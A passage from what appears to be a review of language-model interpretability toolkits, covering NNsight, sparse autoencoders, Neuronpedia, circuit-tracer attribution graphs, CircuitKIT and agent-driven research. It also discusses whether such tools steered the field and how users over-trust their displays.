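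GPT-2 users can run into the same fault. The page for NNsight 0.6.2 says that GPT-2's layers return tuples and uses `output[0][:] = 0` in its first example. NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, says the layers return plain tensors and drops the `[0]`. The old line still gives the right result for a single prompt, so a test on one sentence before a large batch won't reveal the fault.

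### nnterp's names and checks

nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight. For each type of model, it keeps a list of the original names and their replacements, so that GPT-2's `h` becomes `layers` and its `attn` becomes `self_attn`. The original names still work. `model.layers_output[5]` then means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, and always returns the hidden states themselves, whether or not the layer wraps them in a tuple.

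When a model loads, nnterp runs four tests:

- The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes.
- The attention weights add up to 1, if the user has asked for them.
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping layers "preserve[s] causality", which presumably means that a skip affects only what the model computes afterwards.

Dumas reports that these tests caught the 4.54 fault on the day of the release. According to the *nnterp* documentation, a model that loads without errors is "probably working correctly", even if nobody has tested that architecture. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper more cautiously calls the tests sanity checks rather than guarantees. In GPT-2, for instance, the heads' combined output has 768 coordinates both before and after the layer mixes it. A hook on the wrong side of that step would read values of the right shape, and changing them would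 change the model's output, so the hook could pass the tests. Access to attention weights is especially fragile because it depends on the names of variables inside Hugging Face's code.

Silent faults are common in language model software. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 of them in programs that serve models to users. The most frequent symptom, in about 44% of cases, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests. People noticed because those tests have answer keys. Experiments on a model's internals usually have no answer key, so a patch that never reached the model can be mistaken for the ordinary finding that a layer has no effect.

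Researchers can catch mistakes in their code by including a patch whose result they know in advance. In the experiment with Mary and John, patching the third name as it enters layer 0 must give a recovery of 1. The faulty batch of 32 would give 0.03, which only a coding mistake could explain.

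## Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer: shared catalogues of features and circuits

NNsight and pyvene return numbers, which is enough for experiments on a head or a layer. Many interpretability researchers now study smaller units called features. A model can have millions of these, each identified only by an index, such as feature 3829 in layer 8, and researchers usually have to read the texts that activate a feature to guess what it represents. Visual interfaces therefore became central again, this time as shared websites where people look up features and the connections between them.

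### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers proposed features as a replacement for neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a single neuron responds to many concepts, probably because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Neurons are also rarely exactly zero, so it's hard to say when one is active.

Sparse autoencoders, which Interpreto can use to rebuild activations from a few patterns, provide these features. For an activation vector *h*, a sparse autoencoder computes

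$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where *f* removes negative values and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of *h*. Each coordinate of *z* is a feature. There are often 32 times as many features as coordinates in *h*, which would be 24,576 for the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 small hidden state. A common training objective is to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

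The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes feature activity so that most features stay at zero for any given token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two.

In an invented example, *h* has two coordinates and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for French and (−0.6, −0.8) for recipes. The encoder takes the dot product of *h* with each direction. If *h* is (−1.2, −1.6), the results are −1.2, −1.6 and 2. Only the recipe feature has a positive result, so only it stays active, and multiplying its direction by 2 gives back *h* exactly. A researcher looking at the first coordinate alone would see it respond to both legal text and recipes.

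The penalty makes the reconstruction slightly worse. With λ = 0.1, lowering the recipe feature from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training produces the less accurate value. Some versions avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest features. The objective also doesn't ensure that a feature matches a human concept or that the language model uses it, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

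### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Training these dictionaries of features takes a lot of data. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that storing the activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens. Sharing trained dictionaries saves other researchers from training their own. Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024) built *SAELens*, a Python library for training, loading and analysing these dictionaries. According to an early version of its documentation, loading a published dictionary takes little more than one line of code.

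The website Neuronpedia makes the features public and lets visitors search 50 million features and other vectors. In November 2025 it added a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model on the site at the time. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes the page for each feature, which shows the texts that activate the feature most, a short label, and the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. Visitors can vote on the label, write a better one, or type their own text to see whether it activates the feature. They can also use the feature to steer a model.

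One feature on Neuronpedia is labelled "documentation links and related topics". It is active on 0.006% of tokens, or about one in 17,000. It raises the scores of "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and lowers those of "official" and "documentation". This would make sense if the feature is active just after the word "documentation", where a section title is more likely than a repetition. A reader who saw only the label would not know that the feature makes the word "documentation" less likely.

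Language models write most of these labels. The method described in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives the labelling model 24 tokens around a feature's strongest activation and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. A similar practice misled readers about BERT's neurons, whose apparent meaning changed depending on which collection of texts was used. Some labels have a score out of 100, but a language model produces that too. Visitors can test a label better by typing in new text, including examples that should activate the feature and examples that shouldn't.

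*SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, provides a standard set of tests for comparing whole dictionaries, and visitors to Neuronpedia can browse the results for hundreds of public ones. SAELens has since added a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features. The correct features are known, as were the tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted to test saliency methods, but artificial features may be easier to recover than a language model's own.

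### From features to a graph

A feature page doesn't show what activated the feature in a particular sentence or whether it affected the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method for finding out. It uses transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders. While an autoencoder rebuilds the vector it reads, a transcoder reads the input of a layer's feed-forward part and predicts its output, so it can stand in for that part. In their cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The method has four steps:

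1. **Build a replacement model.** Transcoders take the place of the feed-forward parts. For the prompt under study, the attention weights and rescaling factors keep the values they had in the original model. An error term makes up for whatever the transcoders got wrong, so the output matches the original exactly.
2. **Draw an attribution graph.** Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another.
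3. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
4. **Intervene.** The researcher changes some features in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the graph suggests.

The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. Because the attention weights and rescaling factors are fixed, such contributions add up to the target feature's whole input.

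Pruning also has to count indirect routes. The program takes the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is now the table of these shares, the total influence along routes of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. If "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 0.5 of the input to the output token, this route counts for 0.3.

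For one prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes in the graph, and the default setting left 55. Completeness, the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error terms, fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so the smaller graph was easier to read but explained less of the computation.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In May 2025, participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for the method, with an interface on Neuronpedia (Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025)). Users can draw graphs in a browser without writing code, and had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint review. One published graph, for Gemma-2 2B and the phrase "The keys on the cabinet", includes a feature that seems to be active at the end of plural subjects. A model needs this information about the subject to choose "are".

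In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph showed both a memorized link from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a route in which the model first worked out "Texas".

Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B with a dictionary of 2.5 million cross-layer features. They found a group of features for Texas, and a matching group for California in a prompt about Oakland. In the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values (presumably those from the Oakland prompt). The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%.

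If the features had only tracked the topic, this swap would probably not have produced the capital of California in particular. But the changes were very large, so the experiment shows only that these features can determine the answer, not how much they contribute at their normal strength. It also can't rule out the direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the joint review reports for Gemma too.

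The output also gives better evidence than a change in the other features would. In this form of intervention, changes can't have knock-on effects within the chosen range of layers, here 16 to 21. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues point out that direct effects on features inside such a range are therefore guaranteed to match the graph.

In a second test, Hanna and colleagues prompted Gemma with the Spanish translation of "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". When they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English but still wrote about basketball.

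The circuit-tracer library handles models from Llama-3.2 1B and Gemma-2 2B up to Qwen-3 14B. Earlier open-source programs for feature circuits only handled models with up to 2 billion parameters. Gemma-2 2B runs on a free online GPU, while larger models need up to 40 gigabytes of GPU memory. By default, circuit-tracer builds on `HookedTransformer`, the class planned for removal from TransformerLens, but it also has a slower, experimental version based on NNsight.

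### What the graphs leave out

Without the error terms, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest dictionary for an 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model chose the same token only half the time. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and, even with 30 million features, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a request for malicious software written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

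The graphs predict the results of many interventions. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of switching off the first. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the results were similar one layer later and then diverged.

Labels are another source of error. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. They could correct such mistakes by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No comparably complete test exists for a feature labelled "harmful request".

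Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues found 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Researchers therefore group related features by hand, as with the Texas features. The automatic grouping method in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* kept an average completeness of 0.83, but that figure comes from only two graphs, both about capitals.

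The graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they don't explain why a model attends to one word rather than another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that an induction head found that word because it followed "Aunt". TransformerLens users could already find such heads with a few lines of code, so the newer graphs are less informative on this point. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a partial remedy from the group OpenMOSS. For Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia can now draw graphs that include attention units and list the features that make each unit attend where it does. Attention viewers have also returned to the site with HeadVis, which Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* introduced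 in June 2026 and which covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

A graph also describes how a model handles one prompt, rather than its general method. Other research suggests that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like rotation, much as the tiny network for addition modulo 113 did. Attribution graphs for addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. The joint review suggests that transcoders may "shatter" such geometric structures, since their training rewards preserving information but not shape.

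Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### CircuitKIT

circuit-tracer leaves it to users to decide which interventions would confirm a graph. For circuits made of attention heads, feed-forward parts or neurons, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, join the search for a circuit with its evaluation. Their library, CircuitKIT, came out in July 2026. It has 13 search methods and six checks, including whether a circuit reappears with different data and whether it outperforms a random selection of the same size.

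Two of the checks measure how well the circuit works without the rest of the model. One replaces the activations outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt, and the other sets them to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The table shows results for GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. It also shows how many of 15 heads known from earlier work were among each method's top 15 components.

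| Search method | Rest replaced | Rest set to zero | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

EAP-GP, a relative of EAP-IG, finds the most known heads but does badly when the rest of the model is set to zero. CD-T, which tracks how much each component contributes to the answer, does well on both checks but finds none of the known heads. Its top components are mostly feed-forward parts, which the original study of this task left unexplained. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method has found the one correct circuit.

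ACDC's poor result contrasts with its result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where it did much better than EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues attribute the poor result to their own set-up, which forced ACDC's edges into a fixed number of components. The ranking of search methods evidently depends on such set-up choices.

The circuits can also be very large. For Llama-3.2-1B, the setting used in these tests kept 371 of 528 components, or 70%. With so much of the model intact, a perfect score after replacing the other components is weak evidence of a specific mechanism. On Gemma-2-2B, a circuit for the same task scored 1.00 when the other components were replaced but 0.24 when they were set to zero, and it did only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of components.

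### AI agents as builders and users

AI models now do some of this work. Lin and colleagues wrote in an April 2026 post that building an interpretability tool often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". The results are scattered and hard to find, so Neuronpedia started a public directory of tools, papers and replications. The post describes an experiment in which David Chanin, one of SAELens's developers, had Claude improve sparse autoencoders on its own, using the benchmark of artificial features to measure progress. It also lists a program that lets coding agents such as Claude Code repeat published interpretability studies on other models.

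*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) goes further, using a group of agents that propose a hypothesis, run the experiments, check the results and revise. The agents can use 32 interpretability methods and a database of 13,000 studies. In one test, they were given only the main claim of each of 16 papers and had to design their own experiments. Three human experts rated the reliability of the agents' work at 83% to 92%, depending on the aspect, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. These ratings don't measure how many of the papers' findings the agents confirmed.

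Mechanist can also read a catalogue of features in place of a human. Evo2 is a model that generates DNA and can't take instructions in words. Mechanist was asked to make the resulting proteins contain a larger share of spiral structures called alpha helices. It searched the descriptions of an existing sparse autoencoder's features and strengthened one linked to helices. The average predicted share rose from 43.8% to 56.6% over 900 sequences. Strengthening a random feature as a control gave 43.2%, which shows that the increase didn't come from just any disturbance of the model. Strengthening the helix feature even more raised the predicted share again, but far fewer sequences could still encode a protein.

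Mechanist can run without supervision, but Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and success criteria, because this makes the findings more reliable.

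## What the toolkits share, where they differ, and whether they steered research

Nearly all the toolkits, from BertViz to circuit-tracer, need access to a model's weights, so they don't work on commercial models offered only as a service. LIT can partly test such models because its simplest functions need only predictions. Most of the toolkits also rely on PyTorch and on Hugging Face's versions of the models. They differ in which values they display and which they let the user change. The last column of the table lists the kind of result that each tool's users usually present as evidence.

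| Tool | What it displays | What the user can change | One example or a dataset | Models | Intended users | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Attention weights; queries and keys in one view | The text | One sentence or pair | Most Hugging Face models; three for the neuron view | NLP researchers | A head's pattern on chosen sentences |
| exBERT | Attention weights; tokens with similar vectors | The text, including masked tokens | One sentence, compared with a corpus | BERT and GPT-2 in the published examples | NLP researchers | Labels shared by the 50 nearest tokens |
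| AllenNLP Interpret | A score for each input word | The text, by automatic swaps and deletions | One text, or many through code | AllenNLP models | Model developers | High scores; predictions that change or survive an edit |
| LIT | Predictions, saliency, attention, embeddings, accuracy | The text, by hand or automatically | Both | Any model a developer can wrap | Model developers and researchers | Accuracy on a slice; paired edits |
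| Ecco | Saliency, word ranks by layer, groups of neurons | The text | One text | GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa at release | Researchers exploring existing models | Word ranks; tokens that activate a group |
| Garcon | Activations at named points | Activations | Both | Anthropic's own models | Anthropic's researchers | Change in output after an edit |
| TransformerLens | Activations at named points | Activations | Usually sets of matched prompts | About 9,000 since version 3.0 | Mechanistic interpretability researchers | Recovery after patching |
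| NNsight | Any value in the network | Activations | Both | Any PyTorch network | Researchers, including those without large computers | Change in output after an edit |
| pyvene | Activations listed in a configuration | Activations | Pairs of base and source texts | Transformers and recurrent networks | Researchers testing a proposed algorithm | Share of swaps that match the algorithm |
| circuit-tracer with Neuronpedia | Graphs of features | Features | One prompt per graph | Open models, mostly 1 to 14 billion parameters | Researchers, including those who don't write code | A graph, then a change to its features |

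### Gender bias in four forms

Gender bias was a standard example for these tools, which makes it easy to compare the questions people asked with them. BertViz shows where "She" attends, AllenNLP Interpret estimates which words the prediction "nurse" is sensitive to, and LIT counts how often a model resolves male and female pronouns correctly. Vig and colleagues wrote their own code for the causal mediation study, which measures how much a given attention head contributes to the bias.

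The LIT result and the mediation study address the same subject, but the tool largely determined what kind of answer was possible. A developer deciding whether to release a model would learn most from the LIT result, which is an error rate over many sentences. A researcher who wants to know where GPT-2 computes the bias needs the mediation study.

Researchers mostly used the NLP tools for error analysis, bias checks and questions about grammar, and the mechanistic libraries for experiments on a few heads, neurons or features in one narrow task. Error analysis starts with examples a model gets wrong, while mechanistic work often starts with examples it gets right. The best-known circuit study used sentences about Mary and John that GPT-2 small nearly always completes correctly.

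The divide between visualization and intervention toolkits has exceptions on both sides. A LIT user who deletes "not" and reruns the classifier is doing an experiment, and so is an exBERT user who masks a word. NeuroX users could switch off neurons, and Seq2Seq-Vis users could overwrite attention weights, years before TransformerLens existed. Circuit-tracer belongs to the mechanistic tradition, but its main output is a picture. Its users read feature labels much as BertViz users read attention patterns, and they have to run a separate intervention to test what they see.

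Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give a strict definition of "mechanistic" that doesn't match the division between the two groups of tools. By their definition, research is mechanistic if it finds causes in a model's intermediate representations. Switching off a neuron in NeuroX qualifies, but editing a sentence in LIT doesn't, because the user compares only inputs with outputs. A label on Neuronpedia qualifies only once someone changes the feature and measures the effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that many people now use the word much more loosely, for any study of a model's internals or for the work of a particular community.

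### What takes one line of code

The argument that tools steer research rests on how much work each method takes. Suppose reading the attention weights takes one line of code, while swapping an activation between two runs takes a week of rewriting the model. In a month, a researcher could look at every head in several models or run four swaps. Many would look at the heads, even if they would learn more from a swap.

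Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers, several of whom described software influencing what researchers work on. One said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Another recalled spending about 90% of the time reimplementing papers before shared frameworks became common. Gururaja and colleagues call this effect a "software lottery", after Sara Hooker's argument that ideas in machine learning succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. They also compare popular software to funding, because it makes some projects easier and so makes everything that doesn't fit it harder by comparison.

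The interviewees were talking about general frameworks such as PyTorch and about Hugging Face's library, not attention viewers. They also described their own field from memory. The interviews make the effect plausible for interpretability tools, but they don't measure it.

Attention viewers are a more direct example. Most show the attention weights, which Hugging Face's library supplies on request, but not the vectors that the weights multiply. The library's convenience may be one reason, but the weights are also easy to draw, since there is one number between 0 and 1 for each pair of words. Bahdanau and colleagues drew them in 2014, before any such library existed.

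Developers of the mechanistic libraries wanted to make experiments quick. Elhage and colleagues judge interpretability tools partly by "time to first plot", a measure they learned from users of the Julia programming language. They argue that some kinds of experiment become possible only when the software is fast enough and works on large models. The benefit of Garcon they value most is that it changed how their team works with models. According to its introduction, TransformerLens similarly aims to keep the gap between an idea and its result as small as possible, so that research feels like play.

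When Anthropic released circuit-tracer, it also published attribution graphs that it hadn't yet analysed and invited people to look for interesting circuits in them. This directed users to particular prompts as well as to a method.

These statements are mainly evidence of what the builders intended, and builders hope their tools matter. Elhage and colleagues do report a change in their own work, but they were already studying circuits and built Garcon to continue that work on larger models. The first study listed in TransformerLens' *Gallery*, a page of research that used the library, is the analysis of addition modulo 113. Its first author, Nanda, created the library and might well have studied that tiny network without it.

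The best single example of a toolkit steering research is the "nurse" head, which Vig noticed in BertViz and helped test in the causal mediation study a year later. BertViz probably did lead to that experiment, though Vig had built the tool himself.

### A citation graph and a survey

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured the influence of interpretability and analysis research on the rest of NLP. They built a graph of 185,384 papers, comprising everything published at the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2018 and 2023 and those papers' references and citations. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

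The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed in both years. Papers at the two conferences cited interpretability papers 2,283 times, and only 37% of these citations came from other interpretability papers. In the survey, 60% of the people outside the field said interpretability work gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and can't do. Among those in the field, the figures were 91% and 77%.

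Interpretability research had a weaker influence on the most cited NLP work. Of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Most respondents thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its impact lower than the others did.

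All of this evidence concerns papers, and a tool's influence can be quite different, since a researcher may use BertViz every week without citing it or cite it without running it. One possible answer in the survey was that interpretability work "adds useful tools" for visualizing, evaluating or understanding a model. That is close to the claim that toolkits steered research, but the discussion of these answers gives percentages for ideas, views of models and explanations of results, not for tools.

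Respondents also named papers that had influenced their own work, and 29 papers came up more than once. About ten of these analyse a model's representations, seven involve probing, six attention, five interventions and five attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps. (A paper can have several of these themes.) The numbers are too small to rank the methods, but attention and saliency, the subjects of the popular viewers, clearly don't dominate the list. They should if convenient viewers had decided what people studied, so the list is indirect evidence against that claim.

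Probing also needs little more than hidden states, which Hugging Face's library returns as easily as attention weights. So if software influenced this research, that library probably had more effect than any viewer built on it.

Mosbach and colleagues left out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, and the forums and company blogs where much of the mechanistic work appeared. Their citation graph therefore provides little evidence about TransformerLens or Garcon.

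### Two communities, similar methods

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models. Saliency maps were the main method for explaining those models, but they were drawing growing criticism. Olah wanted to distinguish them from the study of circuits, which was a new approach in computer vision.

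When these researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had been studying attention heads, probing hidden states and intervening on neurons for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of that work. Many came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk that understanding them better could reduce. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and some later complained that its papers ignored or reinvented their work.

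Nanda's guide to mechanistic interpretability and the TransformerLens notebook both traced activation patching to Kevin Meng's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead credit two papers from 2020, the causal mediation study and one by Atticus Geiger and others.

In this account, the two communities separated because of culture, safety concerns, publication habits and funding, not software. Both writers come from the older NLP community and take some of their evidence from social media posts, so someone from the mechanistic side might explain the split differently. But the dates alone are evidence against a strong claim that the toolkits steered research, because researchers were patching activations with their own code about two years before TransformerLens made it easy.

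A weaker claim about the libraries' influence fits the dates better. They may have made patching, a technique that a few specialists used, easy enough for a student to try in an afternoon. But the mechanistic interpretability field also gained people and grant money in the same years, so the libraries alone can't explain why patching spread.

### Models, training, venues and people

The available models could explain much of the same pattern. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited BERT. Users often fine-tune BERT to give a text one label, so it is natural to ask which words led to that label. GPT-2 predicts the next token, so a researcher can compare the scores of "Mary" and "John" as the next token and look for the attention heads that affect the difference. The change from BERT to GPT-style models would therefore have changed researchers'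 questions even with the same tools.

BERT's success may also explain when the tools appeared. People interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described a cycle in NLP. Researchers first apply a successful new method to every task they can. Once the easy results run out, they turn to its flaws, and work on interpretability and bias becomes more prominent. BERT came out in late 2018, and the main NLP toolkits followed between 2019 and 2021. BERT's success could have produced both the tools and the studies that resemble them.

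Linguistic training clearly influenced the questions researchers asked. The prize-winning study at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on subject-verb agreement, came out before BertViz. Clark and colleagues had to know which grammatical relations to look for in BERT's heads, and no attention viewer could have supplied that knowledge. Saphra and Wiegreffe still find more interest in linguistics among NLP researchers than among mechanistic interpretability researchers.

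Publication venues matter too. ACL's system demonstrations gave NLP researchers a reason to turn their code into usable programs, and from 2020 its interpretability track gave their findings a place in the main conference. Mechanistic researchers had neither incentive as long as they published on forums. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) also finds that NLP, machine learning and computer vision papers each cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose citations uniformly. Some of this is unavoidable, since people cite work on their own subject, and the study doesn't treat mechanistic researchers as a separate group. But researchers who rarely read each other's papers would probably develop different tools and questions, regardless of whether the tools or the questions came first.

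A few people worked on both the tools and the experiments. Sebastian Gehrmann contributed to LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, exBERT, LIT and the causal mediation study. The Seq2Seq-Vis paper called for hooks two years before that study. Eric Wallace helped devise input reduction before building it into AllenNLP Interpret. In these cases, interest in the question came before the tool, or at least alongside it.

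Separating these explanations would require a software change unrelated to the models' popularity. TransformerLens 3.0 comes fairly close because it added support for thousands of models at once. If tools steer research, studies of the newly supported models should increase faster than studies of comparable models that the library still can't load.

### Trusting the display

Tools can also influence research after someone has chosen a question, by making an answer look more certain than it is. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Interpreting Interpretability*, though not with language models. They asked data scientists to understand a model that uses a table of census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, which also appears in ferret. Others used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each column of the table,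 so users can look at the curves directly.

Kaur and colleagues first gave 11 data scientists a notebook based on six common problems, several of which they had planted in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several said they trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

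In a survey of 197 people, about half saw charts with rearranged column names, which made the least important columns appear to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated it about as ready for use and were no more likely to mention suspicions. About two-thirds of all participants considered it ready. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the scores in a chart of a single prediction, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model.

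Interpretability researchers probably know their tools better than these participants did, so the figures may overstate the problem among researchers. But age and working hours are much easier to understand than a coordinate of BERT's hidden state, and annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues saw patterns even along random directions.

Researchers can also place too much trust in code that doesn't produce visualizations. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that bugs in shared toolkits are hard to find because users assume the library is correct. One had used a popular evaluation program whose unstated assumption about input format led to hugely inflated scores on a well-known dataset.
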